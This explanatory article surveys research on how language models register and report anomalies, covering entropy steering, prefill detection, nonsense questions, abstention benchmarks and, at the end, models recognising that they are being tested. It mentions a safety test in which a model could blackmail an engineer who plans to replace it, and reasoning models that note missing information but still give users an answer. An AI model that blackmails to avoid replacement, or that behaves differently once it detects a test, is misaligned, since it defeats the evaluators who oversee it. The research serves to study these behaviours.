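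This shows that entropy responds to surprising tokens, but not that the surprise directions are responsible, because an unusual word changes many things about a text. G. and Lindsey therefore kept the text the same and steered the hidden states in layers 0 to 39, out of 80, towards the average for each level of surprise. Steering towards high surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction, and steering towards low surprise lowered it.

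A second steering experiment makes this more convincing. The hidden states also carry information about the model's own entropy, and it would be natural to guess that this information controls how certain the forecast is. But when the researchers steered along the entropy directions, over a range of 0.93 nats, the actual entropy moved by only 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 on web text. The network encodes both quantities, and only the directions for surprise had much effect. (The two experiments used different layers and strengths, so they aren't a perfect match, but the entropy steering was the stronger of the two relative to the bins.)

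This result suggests that when a model reads the pizza sentence, the tokens about figs and goat cheese would first push its hidden states towards high surprise and make it less certain about what comes next. The anomaly would affect the model's predictions even if the model never commented on it.

### Lower entropy on the model's own text

A model reads its own answer as it writes. Researchers call text the model is producing *on-policy* and text from elsewhere *off-policy*. G. and Lindsey found that the entropy of post-trained models was three to four times lower on-policy than off-policy. The gap appeared across model families and sizes and was largest when the model wrote as its default assistant character. In a companion paper, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) reports that base models cannot recognise when they are the ones writing.

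The fitted line helps explain the gap. When a model samples tokens from its own predictions, their excess surprisal averages zero, so surprise doesn't raise entropy over time, and in chat the negative β lowers it. Text by another writer tends to contain more surprises than the model predicted, and each one raises entropy.

Low entropy alone would be weak evidence of recognition, because post-training might make a model more confident whenever it writes as an assistant. A further experiment addresses this by keeping the words the same and changing only whether they fit what the model was about to generate.

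The researchers wrote eight pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair left the topic open ("Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting"), and the other fixed it ("Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting"). Across 50 answers to each open prompt, the instruction-tuned model wrote about far fewer topics than the base model. Its topic seemed to be largely settled before it wrote its first word.

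They then started the answer to both prompts with the same few words, such as "Haggis is". The model had written these words itself in reply to the prompt about haggis, so they matched its style. But after the open prompt, the words usually conflicted with the food the model would have chosen. The instruction-tuned model's entropy over the next 300 or so tokens was higher after the open prompt in all eight domains. The base model showed the reverse, perhaps because it had not already settled on an answer and "Haggis is" simply narrowed the options.

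So the instruction-tuned model's uncertainty depends partly on whether a text departs from the model's plan. This kind of anomaly differs from the pizza sentence, which didn't fit its surroundings, because "Haggis is" is a good way to begin an essay about an interesting food.

### Explicit verdicts on a prefill

The next experiment tested whether the model could also report the mismatch. The instructions said there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of the answer. The model had to answer the question, look for signs of a prefill, and end with a verdict of "prefilled" or "not prefilled".

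G. and Lindsey suspected that the model compares its answer with an intention stored at the tokens of the user's question. They tested this with a form of patching. A transformer keeps the keys and values it computes for earlier tokens so that later tokens can use them. The researchers replaced the keys and values for the open question with those computed for the specific one, and left the answer unchanged.

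With a real prefill about haggis, the patch made the stored intention match the text. Before the patch, the model gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 in the five domains where short prefills reliably triggered detection. After the patch, the probability fell below 0.01 in four of those domains and to 0.16 in the fifth.

The patch also worked in reverse. When the model had freely chosen another food, replacing the stored question with the one about haggis could make it report a prefill that never happened. This was possible in all eight domains when the patch began at the right point, but in only five when it began at the first token.

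The patch changed the verdict even when the researchers applied it after the model had finished its answer, just before it began to examine the text. The model therefore seems to make this comparison when it reports on the text, instead of storing a verdict while it writes.

The signal that changes the model's verdict is separate from the signal that raises entropy, at least for these prefills. Researchers split the patch's effect on attention into two parts, one inside the space of surprise and entropy directions and the other outside it. The part inside left the verdict unchanged, while the part outside reproduced the full effect.

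That result is strong for this comparison, but it doesn't show that reports of anomalies don't depend on surprise in general. The patch changed only the stored question, so it tested only how the question affects the verdict. Surprise might still matter for a prefill with odd spelling or a foreign style. The content of a prefill can matter too. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026), two Qwen models disowned harmful prefills more often than their own text, but they didn't do this for harmless prefills.

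Even when the model correctly identifies a prefill, its explanation may be wrong. In one example, after a prefill about the colour blue, it correctly answered "prefilled" and explained that the first sentence was "a bit more poetic than my usual tone". But the instructions had told it to look for changes in style, and the patching experiments suggest that a mismatch in topic can determine the verdict. Those experiments didn't test the colour example, so the model's explanation could still be true.

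A simpler task also gives evidence that low surprise doesn't settle authorship. G. showed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct one-sentence summaries and asked whether it had written them. It gave its own summaries a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 of being its own. When 22 characters, such as a librarian, a pirate and a dragon, wrote the summaries, the model was less likely to claim those that left it more uncertain than the character who wrote them (*r* = −0.81). But it also denied writing famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence, which it had memorised and could predict with very low entropy, so it wasn't simply claiming whatever it found easy to predict.

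### The missing steps

G. and Lindsey don't know how the representation of surprise changes the entropy of the next forecast. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes one possible mechanism, "entropy neurons". These neurons make the hidden state larger in directions that have almost no direct effect on the raw scores for the next token. The network then rescales the hidden state to a standard size before computing those scores, which shrinks the part that does affect them. If this halved the four scores in the textbook's "So long and thanks for" example, the entropy would rise from 1.21 to 1.34 nats without changing how the four words rank. Nobody has shown that the surprise directions act through these neurons.

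It's also unclear how the network encodes whether it is reading its own text. It might use the text's style, the assistant's character or its own stored intentions, and the researchers suspect a mixture. The surprise directions also change with the source of the text. On web text, the instruction-tuned model uses much the same directions as the base model. On its own chat replies the directions are different, though the averages mostly keep their arrangement. A surprise probe trained on web pages could therefore give misleading readings on a model's own answers.

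Surprisingly, instruction tuning and a common form of preference training were enough to produce some of the effect, even though both use responses that the model didn't write during that training. G. and Lindsey suggest a feedback loop in which post-training makes the model more confident on assistant-style text, so its own replies contain fewer surprising tokens, and the mechanism already present in the base model then lowers entropy further. They haven't tested this explanation, and reinforcement learning on a model's own answers might produce a different kind of recognition.

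The patching and steering experiments used short, simple prompts and only one model, Llama-3.1-70B, which is well behind the best current models. An AI agent reads a mixture of its own messages, web pages, files and program output, and it is unknown how the entropy signal behaves when the source changes every few lines.

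## Why a model that registers an anomaly may or may not mention it

An anomaly *registers* with a model if it measurably changes the model's hidden states or probabilities. The surprise signals in Llama-3.1-70B meet this standard even when the model writes nothing about them. A model *reports* an anomaly only if its output states that something is wrong. People who chat with a model see only its reports, so they can't tell from a straight answer to a silly question whether the anomaly registered.

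### Nonsense questions for GPT-3

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was a base model. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), Kevin Lacker began every session with OpenAI's suggested prompt for question answering, which contained five factual questions and their answers, and then added his own questions. GPT-3 answered that the sun has one eye, that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, and that you sporgle a morgle by using a sporgle. It named Queen Elizabeth I as president of the United States in 1600. When Lacker asked whether it understood the questions, it answered that it did.

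Lacker concluded that GPT-3 could not quite flag a question as nonsense, but he warned that a different prompt could change its behaviour drastically. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI wrote a prompt that began by describing a conversation with "a brilliant AI" that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense. It also included two examples of nonsense questions. With this prompt, GPT-3 started to reply "yo be real".

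Sabeti (2020), in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, tried this on 51 questions, using a longer prompt with eight sensible examples and five nonsensical ones. The software always chose the most probable next token. In the table, a sensible question counts as handled correctly if GPT-3 tried to answer it, even if the answer was false.

| Type of question | Example | Handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
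| Common facts | "What is the capital of California?" | 10 of 10 |
| Less common or more complicated | "Should advertising be outlawed?" | 8 of 10 |
| Physically impossible | "Can a human swallow an elephant whole?" | 6 of 6 |
| Unknowable | "What have I got in my pocket?" | 5 of 10 |
| Nonsense | "How much does red weigh?" | 14 of 15 |

GPT-3 flagged 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. The only nonsense question it missed was about the volume of a square, which people also ask seriously.

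The tally slightly overstates how well GPT-3 did. GPT-3 first flagged a question about how a hard drive works, apparently because both examples beginning with "How" were nonsense. Sabeti added two sensible "How" questions to the prompt and counted the second attempt. The tally also leaves out eight sensible questions written to resemble the nonsense examples. GPT-3 flagged six of these, including "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" It was therefore relying partly on resemblance to the examples, but not entirely, since it flagged a question about a foot's eyes and correctly answered one about a spider's.

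### How much a straight answer reveals

Cammarata's explanation was that GPT-3 is "trying to complete what it thinks the AI would do". Every question in Lacker's prompt had received a straight answer, so a good predictor should give a high probability to another one. Even when the prompt allowed objections, the probabilities of the two kinds of reply were fairly close. Asked how many bonks are in a quoit, GPT-3 gave a probability of 36% to "yo", the start of an objection, and 17.5% to "A", which would have led to "A quoit has two bonks."

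An example with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose GPT-3 always registers nonsense. After Lacker's prompt, it assigns a probability of 0.02 to being in the kind of conversation where the answerer objects to nonsense, and such an answerer objects 90% of the time. The probability of an objection is then 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018. If Cammarata's introduction raises the 0.02 to 0.95, that probability rises to 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. Suppose also that a model that never registers nonsense gives a straight answer 99% of the time with either prompt.

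| Prompt | Straight answer if nonsense registers | Straight answer if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacker's | 0.982 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Cammarata's | 0.145 | 0.99 | 6.8 |

With Lacker's prompt, a model is about equally likely to give a straight answer whether or not it noticed the problem, so the answer is almost no evidence of whether it did. The same kind of answer with Cammarata's prompt is fairly good evidence that the model missed the problem.

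GPT-3 may not have registered the nonsense in Lacker's sessions. A hidden state depends on all the earlier text, so the new introduction may have caused the network to compute something it otherwise wouldn't have. Researchers would have had to examine the hidden states under Lacker's prompt to find out.

How someone asks also affects what a model writes about a fault in its tools. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, Mao (2026) had three small open models call a tool repeatedly and made it fail at rates from one call in five to one in 10,000. When the models had to explain each failure immediately, they wrote the longest explanations, at 28.4 words, at a failure rate of one call in 20. Averaging over five ways of asking hid this peak completely. Word count is a crude measure, but it would be a mistake to treat a model's brief remarks about a failure as evidence of a fixed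 level of attention to it.

### Unusual or meaningless

GPT-3 may reply "yo be real" because a question is meaningless or just because it is strange. Ernest Davis (2022), a computer scientist, suspected that GPT-3 was separating run-of-the-mill questions from unusual ones. He also pointed out that people might say "yo be real" to a meaningful question if nobody could be expected to know the answer. His prompt therefore gave GPT-3 three options: answer the question, say "I don't know" if the question was meaningful but GPT-3 couldn't answer it, or say "yo be real" if the question was pure nonsense.

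GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system. (There are nine muses and eight planets.) It gave the same reply when asked whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. As Davis had predicted, it replied this way to questions that are odd but meaningful. GPT-3 also answered "I don't know" to many easy questions, such as whether someone can put a tomato on top of their driver's license and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*.

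These last two replies are mistakes, but they are also evidence against the simplest version of Davis's hypothesis. Hardly anyone asks about tomatoes on driver's licenses, so a model that flagged whatever was unusual should have replied "yo be real". Strangeness did influence the replies, though it doesn't explain all of them. For example, GPT-3 answered "I don't know" about the prophet Amos's mother but "yo be real" about his pet lobster. Davis's judgment seems right that GPT-3 separated the three categories better than chance but not reliably, and that the sample was very small.

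### Asking a model and measuring its probabilities

Grammar is easier to study than nonsense questions, for which researchers have no agreed measure of what the model registered. With grammar, they can compare a model's answer about a sentence with the probability it gives that sentence. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, made this comparison for six models: three versions of Google's Flan-T5 and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 family.

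A researcher can test subject-verb agreement directly by giving a model "The keys to the cabinet" and comparing the probabilities of "is" and "are". The researcher can also quote those words in a prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next. A model that answered perfectly would give the same probabilities both times, but next-token training doesn't guarantee this, because in the second case the model predicts what follows the question rather than the quoted words.

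Hu and Levy compared the two methods on four tasks.

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Predict the last word | "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large…" |
| Choose the more plausible word | "The archer released the arrow / interview" |
| Judge one sentence | Is "Every child have studied" good English? |
| Compare two sentences | "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied"? |

The direct method nearly always did at least as well as the questions. The two methods agreed less as the task and wording moved further from plain word prediction. Models that performed above chance judged grammar more accurately when they saw both sentences together, but a model reading an ordinary document doesn't get that comparison.

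Hu and Levy compare this with the linguist's distinction between *competence*, what a speaker knows, and *performance*, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. They suggest that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it gives to sentences, and its performance in its replies to prompts. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that this distinction doesn't apply to models, because their behaviour directly reflects their competence and more time wouldn't help them. Hu and Levy answer that including examples in the prompt, or letting a model write out some reasoning, can correct its errors. GPT-3's replies to nonsense fit their view better than Katzir's, since a new introduction was enough to change them. But the six models are old, and all of the questions came without examples, so the size of the gap could be quite different in current assistants.

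A model's answer can be accurate without coming from its own probabilities. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song and Mahowald (2025) tested whether the answers of 21 open models drew on their own probabilities. The test compares two models, A and B, that give sentences nearly the same probabilities. If A has special access to its own probabilities, its answers should predict them better than they predict B's. If A's answers predict both equally well, A may just be using general knowledge of English that B shares. The models' answers did not predict their own probabilities better than those of similar models.

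When a model calls a sentence odd, it might be making a new judgement about the text without using the surprisal it computed while reading, so the comment doesn't show that the model has access to that surprisal. The judgement can still be correct. Opus was right that the pizza sentence didn't belong, whether or not it had access to its own surprisal.

### From an unfamiliar name to "I don't know"

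To comment on an anomaly, a base model needs a prompt that makes objections likely. Post-training can make them likely in every conversation by rewarding an assistant for admitting ignorance or correcting a user. This doesn't show whether post-training creates the ability to detect a problem or connects an existing signal to a new reply. Researchers have traced part of the path from signal to reply for one kind of problem, a name that the model doesn't recognise.

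Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name *known* if the model got at least two facts about it right, and *unknown* if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to break up the hidden state at the last token of each name, and looked for features that were active on one group but not the other. Each feature's score for unknown names is

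*s* = share of unknown names on which it is active − share of known names on which it is active

A feature that was active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. The researchers computed the score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and chose the feature with the highest minimum score across the four. This favours features that work for every type of name. The best features were in the middle layers.

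One of these features was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", which each differ from a famous name by a letter or a word. Another was active on the real names, so the features distinguish these small anomalies from the originals.

Ferrando and colleagues next tested whether the features affect what a model writes. They gave 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Steering with the unknown-name feature made the model decline to answer nearly every time, and could also make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Steering with the known-name feature made it decline slightly less often than usual. When they altered the network's weights so that no component could write in the unknown-name direction, the model declined much less often.

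The sparse autoencoders were trained on the *base* model, which had not been trained as an assistant that says "I don't know". It already had a signal for unfamiliar names, and the chat model's refusals depended on that signal. Google has said that the chat model's post-training included data that encouraged refusals, in order to reduce false answers. This post-training seems to have connected the existing signal to refusals.

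The steering was strong, about twice the size of the hidden state it was added to. Ferrando and colleagues compared it with steering along ten random features at the same strength, so disruption alone isn't a good explanation. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, has a similar mechanism, and in a chat it seems to decline to answer by default. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continues with "Pickleball". When a user asks the same thing in a chat, it responds with an apology for not finding a sports figure of that name. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, and an unfamiliar name activates them further. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress them, so when the question is about Michael Jordan, the model answers "Basketball". Strengthening the features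 for familiar names and known answers during the question about Batkin makes the model name an apparently random sport.

This mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but can't answer the question. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the familiar-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them enough made the model decline to answer. A warning can therefore be missing because the model's internal signal of what it can answer is wrong. The account is also incomplete, because activating the unfamiliar-name features during the question about Jordan was not enough to make Haiku decline.

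Name recognition shows how a signal learned in prediction can lead to a report. It also shows that the report can depend as much on the chat format as on the signal. But it can't explain how a model flags a misplaced sentence made of familiar words.

### What post-training rewards

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measures how often assistants decline to give a definite answer when they should. One of its examples gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, without stating the dog's weight. A good reply would ask for the weight or point out that it's missing. The benchmark has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, covering six situations that include false premises, missing information and questions that nobody can answer. Any reply that expresses uncertainty or points out the problem counts as *abstention*.

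The 20 models, all from 2025 or earlier, ranged from abstaining nearly perfectly on one set of unknowable questions to almost never abstaining on a set of medical questions with missing details. Size made little difference. Versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well on average.

Kirichenko and colleagues studied how each stage of post-training affects abstention by testing Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers published a version after every stage. Instruction tuning and preference training generally increased abstention, but not on questions that lacked necessary information. On those, instruction tuning sharply reduced it, perhaps because the training data contained few such questions. The final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, reduced abstention overall.

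The researchers suspect that rewards for correct answers are the reason, and simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" always earns 0, so guessing is always at least as good. If a wrong answer lost 1 point, a guess with probability *p* of being right would earn an average of *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, and abstaining would be better whenever *p* was below 0.5. When every training question has an answer, a model also never earns points for saying that a question has none.

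Reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, have had a lot of training of this general kind. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even on mathematics and science questions. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made its answers more accurate but reduced its abstention or left it unchanged. The models often invented information that was missing from the question.

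The models expressed doubt more often in their written reasoning than in their final answers. A model can write in its reasoning that something is missing and then give the user a number anyway. A system prompt that described when not to answer made both reasoning and ordinary models abstain more often, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying problem.

### Doubts that don't reach the answer

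Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, looked for unexpressed doubts in five small reasoning models. They used mathematics problems that other researchers had made unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary fact. The prompt told the models not to add assumptions, and to answer "I don't know" if a problem couldn't be solved. GPT-3 wasn't given that option in Lacker's sessions.

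Models still often failed to mention that a problem lacked information. One model was asked how much a buyer would save by ordering an appliance through a television advertisement, and it answered 6 dollars without the information needed to work that out. In other cases, a model kept returning to the same missing information until it ran out of tokens. When one problem used the symbol ⊗ without defining it, a model repeatedly noted that the problem might lack information, then tried another interpretation.

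Liu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had run out of tokens, it could correctly answer "I don't know" at one of these points. When asked why the problem was unanswerable, the models often gave the right reason. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the question revealed that the problem had no answer.

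They then trained linear probes on hidden states from the reasoning to separate answerable problems from unanswerable ones. The probes' accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and exceeded 80% by the end for most models. The table compares the models' abstention with and without a method that monitors the reasoning with such a probe. The method encourages the model to abstain when the probe strongly indicates that the problem is unanswerable. The last two columns show whether the method harms performance on ordinary problems.

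| Model | Abstains on unanswerable problems | With the method | Correct on answerable problems | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% | 61% | 62% | 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% | 74% | 70% | 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% | 74% | 70% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% | 78% | 67% | 65% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models "err knowingly". The results do show a gap between registering a problem and reporting it, but "knowingly" may be too strong. The probe used hidden states from text in which a model had often already written about its doubts, so it may have detected those remarks rather than a separate, unspoken judgement. When the researchers interrupted the reasoning, the models were also less confident in "I don't know" on problems where they later failed to abstain. A weak signal overridden by a strong habit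 of answering would explain the results even if the models did not firmly know that the problems had no answer.

### Newer models and plausible nonsense

Questions about the sun's eyes are easy to recognise as absurd. BullshitBench, a benchmark by Peter Gostev, uses questions that combine real technical terms in ways that make no sense. The repository for *BullshitBench v2* describes 100 questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics, written with 13 techniques, such as inventing a plausible framework or applying a real mechanism where it doesn't belong. Three models grade each reply as clear pushback, a partial challenge or accepted nonsense.

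Arena, a company that compares AI models, reports results for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting from early 2026. For some of them, the table gives the share of replies with clear pushback.

| Model | Developer | Clear pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | Alibaba | 78% |
| Grok 4.20 (multi-agent) | xAI | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 48% |
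| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 13% |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | 2% |

Claude models improved rapidly. Claude Opus 4.1 had scored 43%, and The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* dates the improvement to late 2025. Google's scores rose from 15% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 48% for Gemini 3 Pro, then fell to 37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In May 2026, Gostev added OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chat model, which clearly rejected 34 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27.

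Larger models tend to do better, but DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, scores far below Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion. Arena infers that developers can train this behaviour and that it doesn't come from size alone. That's plausible, because scores differ sharply between developers with similarly capable models. These differences also suggest that many low-scoring models could recognise more of the nonsense than they mention, though the scores alone can't establish this.

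*BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, an unsigned reanalysis of 8,000 replies, found that about 6% of the replies graded as accepting nonsense contained explicit remarks that something was wrong. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that "Fiduciary Intensity" is not a standard legal term, then defined it and built a scoring system around it. The critique found these remarks by searching for phrases such as "not a real concept". This crude search matched only a third of the replies that clearly rejected the question, so the true share could be higher.

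Gostev's grading makes sense if the aim is to protect users. Someone who receives a scoring system for Fiduciary Intensity will probably use it, even if the response starts with a remark about the term. But the grades measure how clearly a model objects rather than how often it detects nonsense.

The same problem affects the results on reasoning. Arena found that turning on reasoning reduced clear pushback in several families of models. In the critique's comparison of 25 models with different amounts of reasoning, more reasoning helped 8, hurt 11 and made no significant difference to 6. It mostly helped Claude models, whose replies became slightly shorter, and hurt models whose replies became longer. Graders are instructed to consider whether the answer outweighs the objection, which puts long, helpful replies at a disadvantage.

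This can't be the whole explanation for the harm from reasoning, because AbstentionBench also found a decline, and it counts a caveat as abstention even if the reply goes on to give a partial answer. However, the two benchmarks cover different models, and Claude's gains show that reasoning doesn't have to make a model less willing to object.

### False alarms and model judges

All 100 questions in BullshitBench are nonsense, so a model that rejected every question would score 100%. A high score is therefore desirable only if the model still answers sensible questions. AbstentionBench includes answerable questions to check this, and reports recall and precision. *Recall* is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, and *precision* is the share of its abstentions that were appropriate.

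Sabeti's results for GPT-3 illustrate the difference. GPT-3 flagged 14 of 15 nonsense questions, a recall of 93%. It also flagged 7 sensible questions, so its precision was 14 / 21, or 67%. But nonsense made up 29% of that test, which is far more than most users would ask. If only one question in 100 were nonsense and GPT-3 made errors at the same rates, its precision would be

(0.01 × 14/15) / (0.01 × 14/15 + 0.99 × 7/36) = 0.046

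and about 95% of its objections would be mistaken. A developer who wants an assistant to comment on rare anomalies therefore has to keep false alarms very low, and may reasonably train it to let some anomalies pass. Kirichenko and colleagues found that precision was generally high in the models they tested, so failing to object was the bigger problem.

Both benchmarks also depend on models to grade the replies. The AbstentionBench judge, Llama 3.1 8B, matched human labels on 88% of a sample, which is accurate enough to detect large differences between models but not small ones. The three BullshitBench judges agree about 80% of the time according to Arena, but split on 30% of replies according to the critique. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the middle grade only 5% of the time and judged the other replies as either full successes or complete failures.

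In the reanalysis, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is both a judge and the top-ranked model, graded Anthropic's models slightly lower than the other two judges did, by 0.045 points on a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-5.2 graded OpenAI's models 0.26 points higher than the other judges did, but those models still finished well behind. Favouritism by the judges therefore doesn't explain Claude's lead, though the judges' shared preference for short, blunt refusals could explain part of it.

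## Recognising that a text is a test

Some documents are odd as a whole even though, unlike a nonsense question, they have no fault that a reader can point to. A multiple-choice chemistry question may contain no surprising token, but people who want help seldom write to an assistant in that form, so its source and purpose seem unusual. Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use *evaluation awareness*. Opus's remark about the pizza sentence was an early example, because it included a guess about why somebody had put the sentence there.

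Many weak clues can add up to a confident judgement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one conversation in 1,000 is a test, and that six features of a conversation are each four times as common in tests as in real use. One such feature raises the odds of a test only to about 4 in 1,000. All six together multiply the odds by 4⁶ = 4,096, which makes a test about four times as likely as real use. (This treats the features as independent. Real ones tend to occur together, so they would add less.)

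### Cues that give a test away

In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) had six small models classify prompts as tests or real use and explain their reasoning. Another model sorted the explanations into four kinds.

| Cue | Example |
|---|---|
| Formatting | Lettered answer options, stiff and formal questions |
| Artificial content | Mock websites, simplified names in computer code |
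| Memorised benchmarks | A problem in the style of a well-known test set |
| Reasoning about purpose | A situation that seems designed to check one ability |

A scenario that is too tidy, like a planted fact, can lead a model to reason about why a text was written. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model learns that an engineer is about to replace it and that he is having an affair, which gives it both a motive and an opportunity for blackmail. The two rarely occur together in a real office, where there is also a lot of irrelevant information.

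In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, formatting and artificial content made up over 90% of the reasons models gave. In the largest models, with about 12 billion parameters, they made up about 60%, while memorised benchmarks and reasoning about purpose together made up about 35%. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so Singh and Chaudhary also estimated how much each token contributed to the classification. The most influential 5% of tokens supplied about 70% of the signal in Phi-3 Mini and about 45% in the larger Phi-3 Medium, which suggests that the larger model drew on more of the text.

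Realistic detail may not be enough to hide a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that, in simulated situations designed to elicit misbehaviour, a model's awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the scenario was.

### Asking models to classify transcripts

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise tests. The researchers collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models whether each came from a test or from real use. The best AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models carrying out tasks with tools, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

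Later papers report different scores for people. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives the human score as about 0.92, well above the best model's. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 0.819. That paper used only chat transcripts, so the lower figure may be for that part of the data.

Newer models do better, though on a different collection of transcripts. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts and found AUCs from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. Needham and colleagues had asked every model the same five questions, chosen for their performance with GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues found that using a fixed set of questions can understate a model's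 AUC by up to 0.08, so they chose questions separately for each model.

They also found that models' judgements of whether a conversation is a test depend partly on who wrote the replies. Six models each wrote replies for real-use conversations, and each then judged the conversations of all six. Every judge rated the conversations with Claude Opus 4.5's replies as the least test-like. The writer's identity explained 11% of the variation in scores, but it should have explained none because all of the conversations were real use. If the tests and real conversations in a dataset come from different models, a judge could therefore appear good at spotting tests when it is partly recognising a writing style.

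Nayan and colleagues repeated the measurement on 37 open models, using 500 of Needham and colleagues' chat transcripts. Twenty-four models beat chance, and the best, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUC of 0.714. Instruction tuning raised AUC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a family, while a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07. A base model could detect the difference and still score badly, because the test requires it to answer a question about a transcript, which instruction tuning teaches directly. The gain from tuning therefore doesn't establish that post-training creates the ability.

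Asking a model about testing may also create the suspicion that the question is meant to measure. AUC partly protects against this because it depends only on how the transcripts rank, which doesn't change if the question makes them all seem more test-like by the same amount. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this protection fails if the question affects ambiguous conversations more than obvious ones.

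### Probes for test-like text

Probes avoid this problem because they don't require the model to answer anything. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, studied the 80-layer model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For their main probe, they gave the model questions such as whether it was aware of being evaluated, each followed by a lettered answer, "Yes" or "No". They averaged the hidden states at the answer letter for answers that indicated a test, then subtracted the average for answers that indicated real use to get a direction. To score a new prompt, they measured how far each token's hidden state lay along this direction and averaged over the tokens.

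Researchers trained a probe on each of six sets of examples at every layer, 480 probes in all, and tested them on a part of the Situational Awareness Dataset that mixes prompts from tests and from real use. The main probe did best at layer 23.

| Classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Main probe | 0.816 |
| Probe trained on "yes" and "no" without the question | 0.682 |
| Number of special characters | 0.598 |
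| Prompt length | 0.584 |
| Random direction | 0.517 |

Another probe, trained on examples from the same dataset, reached 0.829 at layer 24. The comparison in the table shows that length and punctuation alone can't explain the result. However, a probe that had learned only the difference between "yes" and "no" got more than halfway from chance to the main probe's score. Nguyen and colleagues also picked the best layer using the same dataset they report scores on, which biases the scores somewhat upward.

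The researchers then applied the main probe to four sets of prompts used to test models for deception. It classified 37%, 81%, 94% and 100% of the prompts in these sets as test-like. The 37% set had shorter entries that resembled real situations. In two of the sets, scripted conversations tended to look more test-like when the model in them behaved deceptively, so the probe may partly respond to deception. It also classified real users' mathematics questions as test-like when they resembled benchmark problems.

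#### Separating format from purpose

Most test questions are laid out like test questions, so a probe can identify them from layout alone. To separate being a test from looking like one, Devbunova used four kinds of prompt with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. She trained a standard probe on ordinary benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, and a second, "paired" probe on all four kinds, so that layout no longer predicted the label. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

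| Prompt | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe detected almost nothing but benchmark layout. When user requests were rewritten in a formal academic tone without that layout, the probe still classified about 0% of them as tests, so formality wasn't the cue.

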